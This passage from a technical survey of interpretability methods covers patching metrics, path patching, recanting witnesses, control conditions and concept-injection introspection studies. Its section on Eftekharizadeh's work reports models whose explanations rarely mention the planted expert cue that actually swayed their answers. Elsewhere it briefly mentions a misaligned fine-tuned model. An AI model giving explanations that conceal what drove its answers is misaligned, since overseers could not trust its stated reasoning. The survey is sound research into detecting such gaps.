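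Probability also distorts the effects it detects, because it depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A component can therefore look important only because another patch has brought the model close to a decision. In factual recall experiments with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the ratio of the effect at the subject's last token to the effect at its middle tokens was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. The logit difference therefore gives much weaker support for the conclusion that the model recalls facts mainly at the last subject token.

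Measures that only record whether the answer changed have a similar problem at the threshold where it changes. In Yavuz's riddles, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each flip the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the clean logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases where it was higher. So whether a group looked unique depended partly on the model's initial confidence. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight.

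Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds to the residual stream. Components that raise the logits of Mary and John equally, such as a head that promotes names in general, don't affect it. This helps an experimenter studying how the model chooses between the two names, but it hides the pathway that makes the model produce a name at all.

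The logit difference can also produce false positives. Suppose it is +3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on a counterfactual prompt with the names swapped. A patch that breaks the model so that every token is equally likely moves the logit difference from −3.5 to 0. On the usual scale this counts as recovering half of the behaviour, although the patch restored no information about the answer. Checking the two logits separately reveals the error, because a patch that restores the answer should raise the logit for "Mary", the correct name on the clean prompt, and not only lower the logit for "John".

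Positive and negative effects can also cancel when scoring a circuit, so one that omits half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones can reproduce the model's full logit difference by accident. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this cancellation because it compares the model's entire output distributions before and after an intervention and increases with deviations in either direction. It also registers changes to tokens unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one measure.

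## Restricting an effect to one path by freezing the others

An ordinary patch does not show whether component A affects the output C only through component B, or affects it directly while B amplifies the signal. A better input pair or outcome measure does not help, because the patch changes A, B and C together under either structure. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to let the change at A reach some later components but not others.

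Researchers can restrict an effect to one path by freezing the components on the other paths. Freezing a component means overwriting its output with its value from the unpatched run on the same input, so that it cannot respond to a change earlier in the network. Wang and colleagues froze heads in a technique they called path patching, which follows an effect from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver.

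### Path patching, pass by pass

The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or it can be the queries, keys or values of an attention head, taken separately. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at every token it can attend to. It attends most where query and key match, and moves the values of the tokens it attends to. The method takes four runs of the model.

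1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save all activations.
2. Run the model on the clean input and save all activations.
3. Run the clean input again, with the sender set to its counterfactual output and every other attention head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLP layers and layer norms (steps that rescale a vector before a component reads it) compute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would take under these conditions.
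4. Run the clean input once more and change only the receiver, which gets the saved value. Let everything after it compute as usual, then compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

The third run blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. The fourth run lets the receiver's effect spread freely, so the method restricts the route up to the receiver but not after it. If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last layer norm and the unembedding come after it, and Wang and colleagues call the result the sender's direct effect. For head 9.9, freezing the later heads reduces the number of routes to the logits from 1,352 to eight. These eight remain because the signal can still go through or around each of three MLP layers.

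An example with three components shows what the extra runs add. Let A equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. In one network, A affects C only through B, with B = 2A and C = B. In the other, A affects C both directly and through B, with B = A and C = A + B.

| Experiment | Output C when B passes the signal along | Output C when B amplifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 2 |
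| Ordinary patch of A | 0 | 0 |
| Patch of the path from A to C, with B frozen | 2 | 1 |
| Patch of the path from A to B | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary patch gives the same result in both networks, but the path patches give different results. To patch the path from A to B in the amplifying network, the experimenter sets A to 0 in the third run and saves the 0 that B would then produce. In the fourth run, the experimenter returns A to 1 and sets B to 0, so C = 1 + 0 = 1.

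In both networks, the two path effects add up to the total effect of 2 only because every step is linear. If C were A × B, with B = A, an ordinary patch would lower C from 1 to 0, and so would each path patch on its own. The path effects would sum to 2, although the total effect is 1. Path effects are therefore not shares of a total unless the network is close to linear over the change the patch makes.

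### Tracing a circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward, using each group of heads they found as the receiver in the next experiment. Every counterfactual prompt had three unrelated names, and they averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

| Receiver | Senders with the largest effects | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which help | Name Mover Heads |
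| Final residual stream | 10.7 and 11.10, which hurt | Negative Name Mover Heads |
| Queries of the Name Mover Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | S-Inhibition Heads |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | Two heads that attend to the first "John" | Duplicate Token Heads |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | Two heads that attend to the token after it | Induction Heads |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | 2.2 and 4.11 | Previous Token Heads |

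Treating the inputs separately gave more specific claims than "this head affects that head". If the S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Mover Heads' queries, patching that path should change where the Name Mover Heads attend. When Wang and colleagues patched it for all four S-Inhibition Heads together, the Name Mover Heads did attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The trace also has gaps that are easy to miss in the finished circuit. Wang and colleagues did not trace the Name Mover Heads' keys or values. They judged that the values simply copy the input tokens, and that the keys at "Mary" were unlikely to hold much about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. Both guesses are reasonable, but the experiment could have tested them. The method also ignores interactions among the receivers, because every head except the sender stays frozen while the experimenter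 computes the new values. Wang and colleagues knew that later Name Mover Heads depend on earlier ones. When they studied which signals the S-Inhibition Heads send, they went back to ordinary patching and let everything after the patch recompute.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) also uses path patching to find what feeds a head that activation patching has already identified. It studies how GPT-2 medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Activation patching pointed to head 11.10 (not the same head as 11.10 in GPT-2 small), which lowers the score of the wrong answer, B. Path patching traced its input to four induction heads, 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2, at the second mention of B. These heads attend to the token just after the first mention, which fits a mechanism that detects the repeated term.

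Path patching can use noising or denoising, but the two require different numbers of paths. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in the toy "Nobel Peace Prize" network, the answer can be restored by denoising only two paths, the one from "Nobel" to the head that copies it and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. This also restores the head's signal to the neuron. Noising everything else requires leaving three paths clean, because the connection from the head to the neuron must also be preserved. Denoising can therefore succeed with a cross-section of the circuit, while noising everything else requires keeping the whole circuit clean.

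### Giving every path its own copy of the input

With one sender and a few receivers, an experimenter can state only simple claims. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. The difficulty is that paths share nodes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

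G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ goes both into f₁ and straight to the end. Overwriting f₀ changes both paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared part of the graph until each consumer has its own copy, which turns the graph into a tree with one input for each path:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are equal, the tree computes exactly what the network computes. To test the path through f₀ and then f₁, the experimenter changes x₃ and keeps the other three fixed.

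For instance, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(y) = y², with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. The intact network gives 9 + 3 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 gives 1 + 3 = 4, so the path through both layers has an effect of 8. Setting only x₁ to 0 gives 9 + 1 = 10, so the path from f₀ straight to the output has an effect of 2. Overwriting f₀'s output with 0 everywhere gives 2, a total effect of 10, but this result alone can't be used to determine how much of the effect each path carries.

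A hypothesis in this framework lists the important paths. These paths receive the reference input and all others receive the counterfactual input. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that this matches Judea Pearl's path-specific effect, which is the change in an outcome when a treatment changes along chosen paths only and every other path keeps its reference value. The chosen paths in Pearl's definition are the unimportant paths in the hypothesis.

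The method has been tried on induction heads in a small transformer with two layers, eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head predicts "athan" because it followed the earlier "N". In the standard account, a first-layer head records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head in the second layer finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies it. This account has three paths: the current token goes directly to the induction heads' queries, the copied token goes directly to their values, and the first-layer head supplies their keys.

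The score compares the patched model's loss at each token with the original model's. It is 100% if the losses match at every token and 0% if the hypothesis does no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter.

| Important paths | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also paths through first-layer heads that read the token at their own position | 48.6% |
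| Also matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 find any token likely to recur | 73.5% |

The three parts of the standard account each scored higher alone (48.7% to 64.1%) than together, because the combined hypothesis cuts more paths. The largest remaining gap came from head 1.5, which also seems to copy words that tend to recur regardless of what comes before them. An ordinary patch of head 1.5 would have confirmed that it matters but left the standard account looking adequate. The final hypothesis, which scored 73.5%, still leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added paths after seeing where the previous version failed, so this score is more a description of this model on this text than a test of a prediction.

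### The recanting witness

In the tree, when x₃ is 0 and x₁ is 1, f₀ passes 0 to f₁ and 2 to the output. This can never happen in the real network, where f₀ is a single component with a single output. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, called a node in this position a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it sends different values along different paths. A node is a recanting witness if the treatment reaches it along a path under study and it then reaches the outcome both along a path under study and along one that the experimenter has blocked.

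One example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received antibiotics as though they had never taken AZT. Pneumonia must then take two values for the same patient. On its direct path to survival, it takes the value it has under AZT, and on the path through antibiotics, it takes the value it would have had without AZT.

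No trial can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without AZT. An example adapted from Avin and colleagues' proof shows why this matters. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. In one world, the first type gets pneumonia only without AZT, and the other two get it only with AZT. In another world, the first type always gets pneumonia, the second gets it only with AZT, and the third never does. A trial in either world finds pneumonia in one third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated ones. Yet AZT changes the outcome for every patient in the first world and for only a third in the second. A quantity that depends on each patient's two outcomes can therefore differ between worlds that no experiment can distinguish. Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect is unidentifiable in this way whenever there is a recanting witness. When there is none,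 experiments can identify the effect, provided that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. Avin and colleagues also note that in special cases such as linear models, the effect is identifiable even with a witness.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the residual stream makes recanting witnesses unavoidable in a transformer. The stream that enters a layer feeds each head in it and also continues past them. Isolating the effect through one head requires the stream to carry clean content into that head and counterfactual content around it, which makes the stream a recanting witness. The same holds for every MLP layer.

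Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising a component gives its path-specific effect with the connections that bypass it held at their counterfactual values. For a head, they define the bypass as the skip connection around the layer's attention step together with the other heads in that layer. In models such as Pythia, where attention and the MLP read the same input in parallel, the bypass also includes that layer's MLP. For an MLP layer in GPT-2, it is only the skip connection. Noising leaves the bypass clean, and its result differs from the path-specific effect by an interaction term.

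An ordinary patch can measure this effect without contradicting the impossibility theorem, which applies to experiments that observe each subject under only one condition. A doctor, for example, sees each patient either with the drug or without it. An interpretability researcher can run the same network on both inputs, save the activations from both runs, and combine them in a third run. The path-specific effect of a transformer component is therefore exactly computable for any pair of prompts. However, this effect describes a network whose parts have received different inputs, a state that may not correspond to any prompt.

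### Severed MLPs and blocked attention

Freezing has also shown which path an effect takes in factual recall. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing method adds noise and then restores clean activations. Restoring an early layer's residual stream at the subject's last token brings back much of the answer. Later heads might read the fact directly from the restored vector, or later MLP layers at the same token might first have to compute the fact from it.

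Meng and colleagues tested how much of the restored vector's effect passes through the MLPs by freezing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run, then restoring the clean vector as before. Restoring the vector at early layers then lost most of its effect, while restoring it at later layers kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention layers in the same way showed no such change from early to late layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the fact, and used this to choose which layer's weights to edit when rewriting a fact.

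The test is good evidence that the early layers' effect depends on the later MLPs, at least under noise. But it also has the weaknesses of noise, because the frozen outputs come from the noised run. The inference that tracing shows where to edit is weaker still. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the results with causal tracing. The size of a layer's tracing effect for a given fact was almost unrelated to how well an edit at that layer worked, and the layer they edited was a far better predictor of success.

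Hase and colleagues' result is compatible with the route Meng and colleagues proposed. Restoring an activation tests whether the information at a site can bring the answer back, while editing weights tests whether new information written there can override the old. A layer that plays little part in retrieving a fact may still be a good place to overwrite it, so localizing a fact does not settle where to edit it, even when the localization experiment excludes the obvious alternative path.

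Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) used a technique called attention knockout to study the next stage, in which the fact travels from the subject to the last token. A head turns its attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Setting the score between two positions to minus infinity makes that weight zero, so the head can move nothing between them. Geva and colleagues did this over several neighbouring layers at once, because if they blocked only one, the others could carry the same information. Blocking attention from the last token to the words that state the relation harmed predictions most in earlier layers, while blocking its attention to the subject harmed them most in later layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

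Attention knockout needs no counterfactual input, but it changes more than the blocked connection. The remaining attention weights must still sum to 1, so they grow. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The head then moves more information from those two tokens, which could partly explain a fall in the correct answer's probability. Everything after the head also recomputes, so knockout blocks one route between two positions without freezing the others.

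### What to freeze and what to recompute

Freezing a component instead of letting it recompute changes what the experiment measures. Wang and colleagues froze the heads and recomputed the MLP layers, so their measure of a head's direct effect includes any amplification of its output by the MLPs. This leaves eight routes from head 9.9 to the logits, and freezing the MLPs as well would leave only one. Both choices are valid, but two papers that report a "direct effect" may be measuring different sets of paths.

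Layer norm can change the result just as much. Before the unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, (6, 8), of which the first favours "Mary" over "John", and the score is ten times the first coordinate divided by the vector's length. The length is 10, so the score is 6. Now a patch removes a head's contribution of (3, 4), leaving (3, 4). If the layer norm is recomputed, the length falls to 5 and the score is still 6, so the head appears to have no effect. If the length is frozen at 10, the score falls to 3, and the head appears to supply half of it. Freezing the length measures what the head wrote in the direction of the answer, while recomputing it measures how much the output depends on the head, including the compensating effect of the normalisation. Wang and colleagues recomputed the layer norms.

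Freezing attention patterns can exclude a real pathway by construction. If an experimenter freezes where every head attends and lets only the moved content change, each head becomes a fixed weighted sum, and the effects along different paths are much easier to add up. But the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so their effect through the Name Mover Heads' queries would be exactly zero with those patterns frozen.

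Recomputed components also have to process mixed inputs. In the third run of path patching, an MLP layer after the sender may receive the sender's counterfactual message that no name occurs twice, alongside clean messages from frozen heads that "John" occurs twice. Any large response could come from this contradiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues limit the problem by feeding the same counterfactual input to all unimportant paths. Suppose three components each compute the same yes-or-no signal, and a later one averages them. If all three receive the same counterfactual input, the average is 0 or 1, as it always is in normal use, but three different inputs could make it one third. Sharing the counterfactual input does not remove the conflict between important and unimportant paths, because the experiment requires giving them different inputs.

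### Too many paths to test

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The two-layer network above has four paths. A path can pass through each layer of GPT-2 small in 26 ways, so the model has about 95 quadrillion paths even at a single token position.

Testing a single hypothesis still takes little compute, because the unimportant paths share one counterfactual input and the software can compute their common parts once. Finding a hypothesis worth testing is harder. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues relied on attention patterns and existing knowledge of induction heads, so they could easily have left a pathway that nobody suspected out of their lists.

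They also tried a simple automatic search on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a somewhat larger number. They ranked heads by the effect of patching each one and added them in that order. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the effect, and 8 of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. They did not claim the search was optimal, and it ranks heads rather than paths.

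A high score of this kind shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote of five identical components, where a hypothesis that includes any three of them fully explains the output. A hypothesis can also omit paths that cancel each other and still score well, even though each path has a large effect on its own and the cancellation may hold only on the tested prompts.

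## Control conditions for the disturbance an intervention causes

Path patching narrows down the route an effect takes, but the disturbance itself may still cause the effect, because any sufficiently strong change to a network's activations alters the output. To claim that the output depends on particular information in a component, an experimenter has to show that the intervention has a larger effect than an equally disruptive change unrelated to that information.

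Let E = G + S, where E is the measured effect, G is the generic part that any comparable disturbance would cause, and S is the part that depends on the information the claim is about. A control condition is a second intervention or measurement for which S should be zero. Subtracting its result from E gives an estimate of S, provided the control produces the same G and G and S are additive.

### Six kinds of control

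One control patches a run with its own activations, by saving head 9.9's output on the clean input and writing it back into the same place. The logit difference should not change. If it does, the software is at fault, for example because it writes to the wrong token or rounds the numbers. This control doesn't measure the disturbance an intervention causes, because the patch leaves the activations unchanged.

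One control is to patch from an input with the same answer. For the prompt about Mary and John, the donor could be "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a book to". Head 9.9's output then comes from a different run but still carries "Mary". If this patch lowers the logit difference by 0.8 and the patch from the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie lowers it by 1.0, only 0.2 of the larger drop depends on the names.

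When an intervention adds or removes a direction in activation space, the usual control is a random direction of the same length, or norm. Matching the norm is enough when adding a vector but not when removing one, because removal deletes only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. In GPT-2 small, which has 768-dimensional activations, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of an activation's length. If the tested direction accounts for 30%, removing it changes the activation about eight times as much. A stricter control is a random direction drawn from the distribution of real activations, or one fitted by the same procedure as the tested direction but with scrambled labels.

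**A matched but unrelated component.** Some heads and MLP layers matter for producing fluent text at all, so ablating them harms almost any behaviour. Ablating the selected component should therefore harm the target behaviour more than ablating others of the same kind, in the same layer and of similar general importance. A comparison with components drawn at random from the whole network is much easier to pass. Experiments that ablate several components together use matched sets of wrong components as controls for the same reason.

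One control keeps the intervention the same and tests the model on an unrelated question. If ablating a Name Mover Head also stops the model from correctly completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", the head's effect on the names may be part of a general breakdown.

A **positive control** checks that the method can detect a real effect, whereas the other controls guard against claiming one that is not there. The experimenter applies the method to a case where the answer is known, such as a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program or a network with a planted pathway. The known effect should be about as large as the one the experimenter is looking for, since a method that finds a large effect may still miss a small one.

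### Asking a model whether it notices an injected thought

Concept injection adds the activation vector for a concept to a running model and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used it to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average of the same recordings for other words. Before asking, the test prompt explained that researchers might inject thoughts. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

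Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials.

The confound is that the vector may make "yes" more likely in general. The model normally answers "no", and a vector that lowers its confidence or favours affirmative answers would change that reply without the model detecting anything. The model might then name dust only because the vector makes words about dust more likely.

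Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. Lindsey also changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust without claiming an injection. The model detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate.

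These results are good evidence that the intervention doesn't push the model hard enough to overturn confident answers, but weaker evidence that it doesn't tip uncertain ones. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the rate of "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% under injection, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. Most of the extra "yes" answers therefore look like a generic effect of the injection.

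Lindsey also injected random vectors. Opus 4.1 reported these only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. The main experiment used strength 2, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the reports. However, concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although they have no obvious meaning and the words the model named followed no pattern. The concept itself may therefore not be what triggers the reports.

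### Questions that the model is unsure about

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected the vector only while the model processed a first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, and removed it before asking the question. The model therefore could not infer the injection from its own altered words, and the vector could not act directly on the answer. They then measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

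With a plain explanation of the procedure, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an added document arguing that language models can introspect, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same injections had the following effects on control questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Largest change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message? | 39.1 points |
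| Clearly no | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| Clearly yes | Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | Under 0.2 points |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Often answered wrongly | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The clear questions are weaker controls than the questions with no agreed answer. A general push towards "yes" could be strong enough to explain the introspection result and still leave the clear questions almost unchanged. The introspection result, a rise from 0.8% to 39.9%, multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" on a clear question starts at 0.002%, the same factor raises it to less than 0.2%. On a question with no agreed answer, the same factor would raise the probability from 50% to about 99%. It moved by at most 8 points, which does not fit a uniform push towards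 "yes".

The results on the confusing questions, which models often get wrong, are harder to dismiss because in several prompt conditions the answers shifted more than those to the introspection questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty, which would matter here because the model may also be uncertain whether it can detect an injected thought. But there were only four confusing questions, and one of them, "Can you remember our previous conversations?", is itself about the model's access to its past.

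A vector of random noise with the same norm had almost no effect. To rule out a general push towards "yes" as the explanation, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Reading the answer from a late layer, they recovered 1.05 bits of information about the concept under the prompt with the introspection document, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely options to about four. However, the model chose "programming" in 43% of all cases and almost never identified cats or bread. The result supports the claim that specific information about the injection persists, but, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept, it does not show that the model recognises the information as an injection. A lingering representation of truth, for example, could make the model more likely to choose "truth" without any such recognition.

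The controls also prevented a false claim of detection. Injecting a vector derived from a version of the model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned raised the probability of "yes" by 2.0 points on introspection questions but by 16.6 points on questions with no agreed answer, so the change was not interpreted as detection. In Llama-3.3-70B, the comparison without an injection was decisive. The introspection document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model's false claims of an injection rose to 97% of trials without one.

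Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe two other 2026 papers that further narrow the interpretation. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that detection does not depend on the content of the injected vector. Shashwat Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input text, which suggests the models respond to anomalies in general.

### When the whole shift is a push towards "yes"

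In Llama-3.1-8B, a general push toward "Yes" seems to explain all of the shift that injection causes when the model is asked about an injected thought. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how much injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", a measure that avoids the floor that probabilities have near zero. At 40 combinations of layer and strength, they compared the shift on this question with the shift on factual questions whose answer is no. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033.

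The small difference is the important result. The correlation would also be perfect if the introspection question always shifted twice as much as the control, even though half of its shift would then be specific to introspection.

An appendix to the same paper contradicts this result. It gives the same two figures for a different set of layers and strengths, with −0.006 as the average shift on the control question alone, and concludes that the "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. The two accounts can't both be right. The main text is more credible because it reports that all 40 points lie on the line where the two shifts are equal, and the rest of the study depends on that finding. Still, the evidence comes from one model and doesn't show that Lindsey's results for much larger models have the same cause.

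Hahami and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no question with forced choices. They either injected a vector into one of several numbered sentences and asked which one contained it, or injected into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. A general push towards "yes" cannot favour one number over another. Models with at least 2 billion parameters did better than chance, while Llama-3.2-1B did not.

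This excludes the bias towards "yes", but not every other route from the injection to a correct answer. For example, the altered activations could draw the attention of later heads to the affected sentence and so make its number more likely. Hahami and colleagues call the general problem causal bypassing, a term they take from Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett. It means that the intervention causes an accurate report through a pathway that does not pass through the internal state in question.

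### Three estimators that failed their controls

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used several controls to test whether a model's explanation of an answer uses the information that caused the answer. The known cause was a cue, a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert (0.4% to 6.4% of cases). Three methods produced results that could have passed as evidence that the explanation uses the cue internally.

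The first method looked for a small set of components that carries the cue's effect on the explanation. One set looked strong, recovering 2.42 times as much of the effect as a random set of the same kind of components from the same layers. On an independent subset of questions, this ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the effect was too small relative to its spread. As a positive control, Eftekharizadeh ran the method on the model's original answer, using a different kind of cue. Here, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times the random baseline. But measuring over the full sequence instead of one token reduced that ratio to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. So the method can detect a large effect, but only with the right readout.

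Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run changed the explanation. The shift was 0.194 when the donor prompt contained the original cue and 0.189 when its cue named a different wrong option, so almost none of it depended on which wrong option the cue named. With donors of matched length, the difference between the two shifts was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. An earlier version of the experiment deleted the cue from the comparison prompt, which moved every later token to a new position. The resulting effect had the expected size, but it came from the change in position.

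For the third method, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the residual stream that encode which option the cue names. For the main models, these directions captured the differences between cues on held-out questions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. Eftekharizadeh then erased the component along such a direction, or replaced it with its value under a different cue, and expressed the effect as a share of the effect of actually changing the cue.

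| Model | Largest clear effect | Comparison with control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | No effect to compare |
| Qwen3-8B | About 0.01% | Too small to matter, and not specific |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | A direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% | Exceeded both controls, but the edit was about 3 and 12 times as large as theirs |

The Llama-3.2-3B result shows why the choice of random direction matters. The effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction with the statistics of real activations, so an experimenter who used only that control would have called the effect specific. But the scrambled-label direction changed the activations by a similar amount and produced most of the effect.

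However, that control may be too strict. The procedure fits the scrambled direction to the same differences between cues but with the wrong labels, so the direction probably still lies in the small region of activation space where the cues differ. Erasing it would then remove some real information about the cue. The comparison shows that the effect is not specific to the claimed pair of options, but not that the explanation does not depend on the cue.

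Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that these methods did not establish that the explanation uses the cue. The explanation could still use it through another direction, a nonlinear code or components outside the tested sets. In the third method, Eftekharizadeh edited one token at one layer, choosing the layer where the cue was easiest to decode. This was layer 2 or 3 in two of the models, and a model does not necessarily use information where it is easy to decode. The cue also remained in the prompt, so attention heads could still read it directly and bypass the edit. In that case, one would expect tiny effects whether or not the explanation depends on the cue.

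Even the pass in Llama-3.2-1B has a problem besides the unequal edits. The explained answer stays fixed while the cue changes, so the cue first agrees with the answer and then contradicts it. The model could be responding to this contradiction rather than to which option the cue names.

### Picking the best site out of many

A control comparison can still mislead if the experimenter chose the site because it gave the largest effect. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects some behaviour, and the measured effect of each varies around zero by chance. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 144 effects will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, and the chance that at least one exceeds 2 standard errors is about 96%. The problem is milder when the effects are real, but part of the top site's lead is still usually due to chance.

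The concept-injection results come from such searches. Lindsey's 20% is the rate at the best layer and strength. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, with accuracy ranging from 50.1% to 84.0%. The most accurate prompt combined a vague question with meaningless filler text.

Hahami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct sentence out of ten in 100% of trials at its best setting, but in only 16.8% on average across settings. With about 500 trials per setting, luck cannot explain the 100% score, so the model can do the task under some conditions, though the low average shows that those conditions are narrow. When asked which injection was stronger, the model averaged 44.1%, below the 50% expected by chance.

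Experimenters can remove the inflation caused by luck by choosing the site on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another. Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for building the methods, 298 for settling the design and 1,616 for a single final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on the 298 questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final test, the effect was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

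Eftekharizadeh also did not choose sites by the effect of intervening on them, even on the development data, because this would bias the later test of specificity. But testing on held-out data already corrects for sites that had large effects by chance, and a control direction at the same site shows whether the site is sensitive to any disturbance. The stricter rule excluded sites where the cue might have had more influence, which makes the failures less informative.

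Checking results repeatedly creates a similar problem. An experimenter who looks after every 100 prompts and stops once the effect seems significant has many chances to mistake noise for an effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter looks. For scores between 0 and 1, an ordinary 95% interval extends at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n) on either side of the average, where n is the number of prompts and δ = 0.05 is the permitted error rate. The simplest confidence sequence replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), and these smaller error rates add up to δ over all n. After 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.070 instead of 0.030.

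A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary and has a much narrower margin. In tests on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task, which restored 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour, the margin was about 0.005 after 2,000 prompts. This version needed 102 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of that behaviour, while the simple version needed 1,875.

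Asiaee recommends correcting for the choice among K components by dividing the permitted error rate by K (the Bonferroni correction). Under the ordinary formula, estimating one head's effect to within 0.05 takes 738 prompts. Estimating all 144 heads' effects this precisely, with a 5% chance of any error, takes 1,732 prompts per head. Asiaee does not report applying this correction to a scan of components, so the number of prompts it requires in practice is untested.

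The scoring rule can also undermine the guarantee. Asiaee's method needs bounded scores, so it sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A useless component that scores +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, but after clipping the average is 0.1. With enough prompts, the interval will exclude zero. Asiaee says the method solves only the estimation problem, because it gives reliable bounds on the chosen score but cannot establish that the score captures the causal structure of interest.

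## Patches that work through a pathway the model does not normally use

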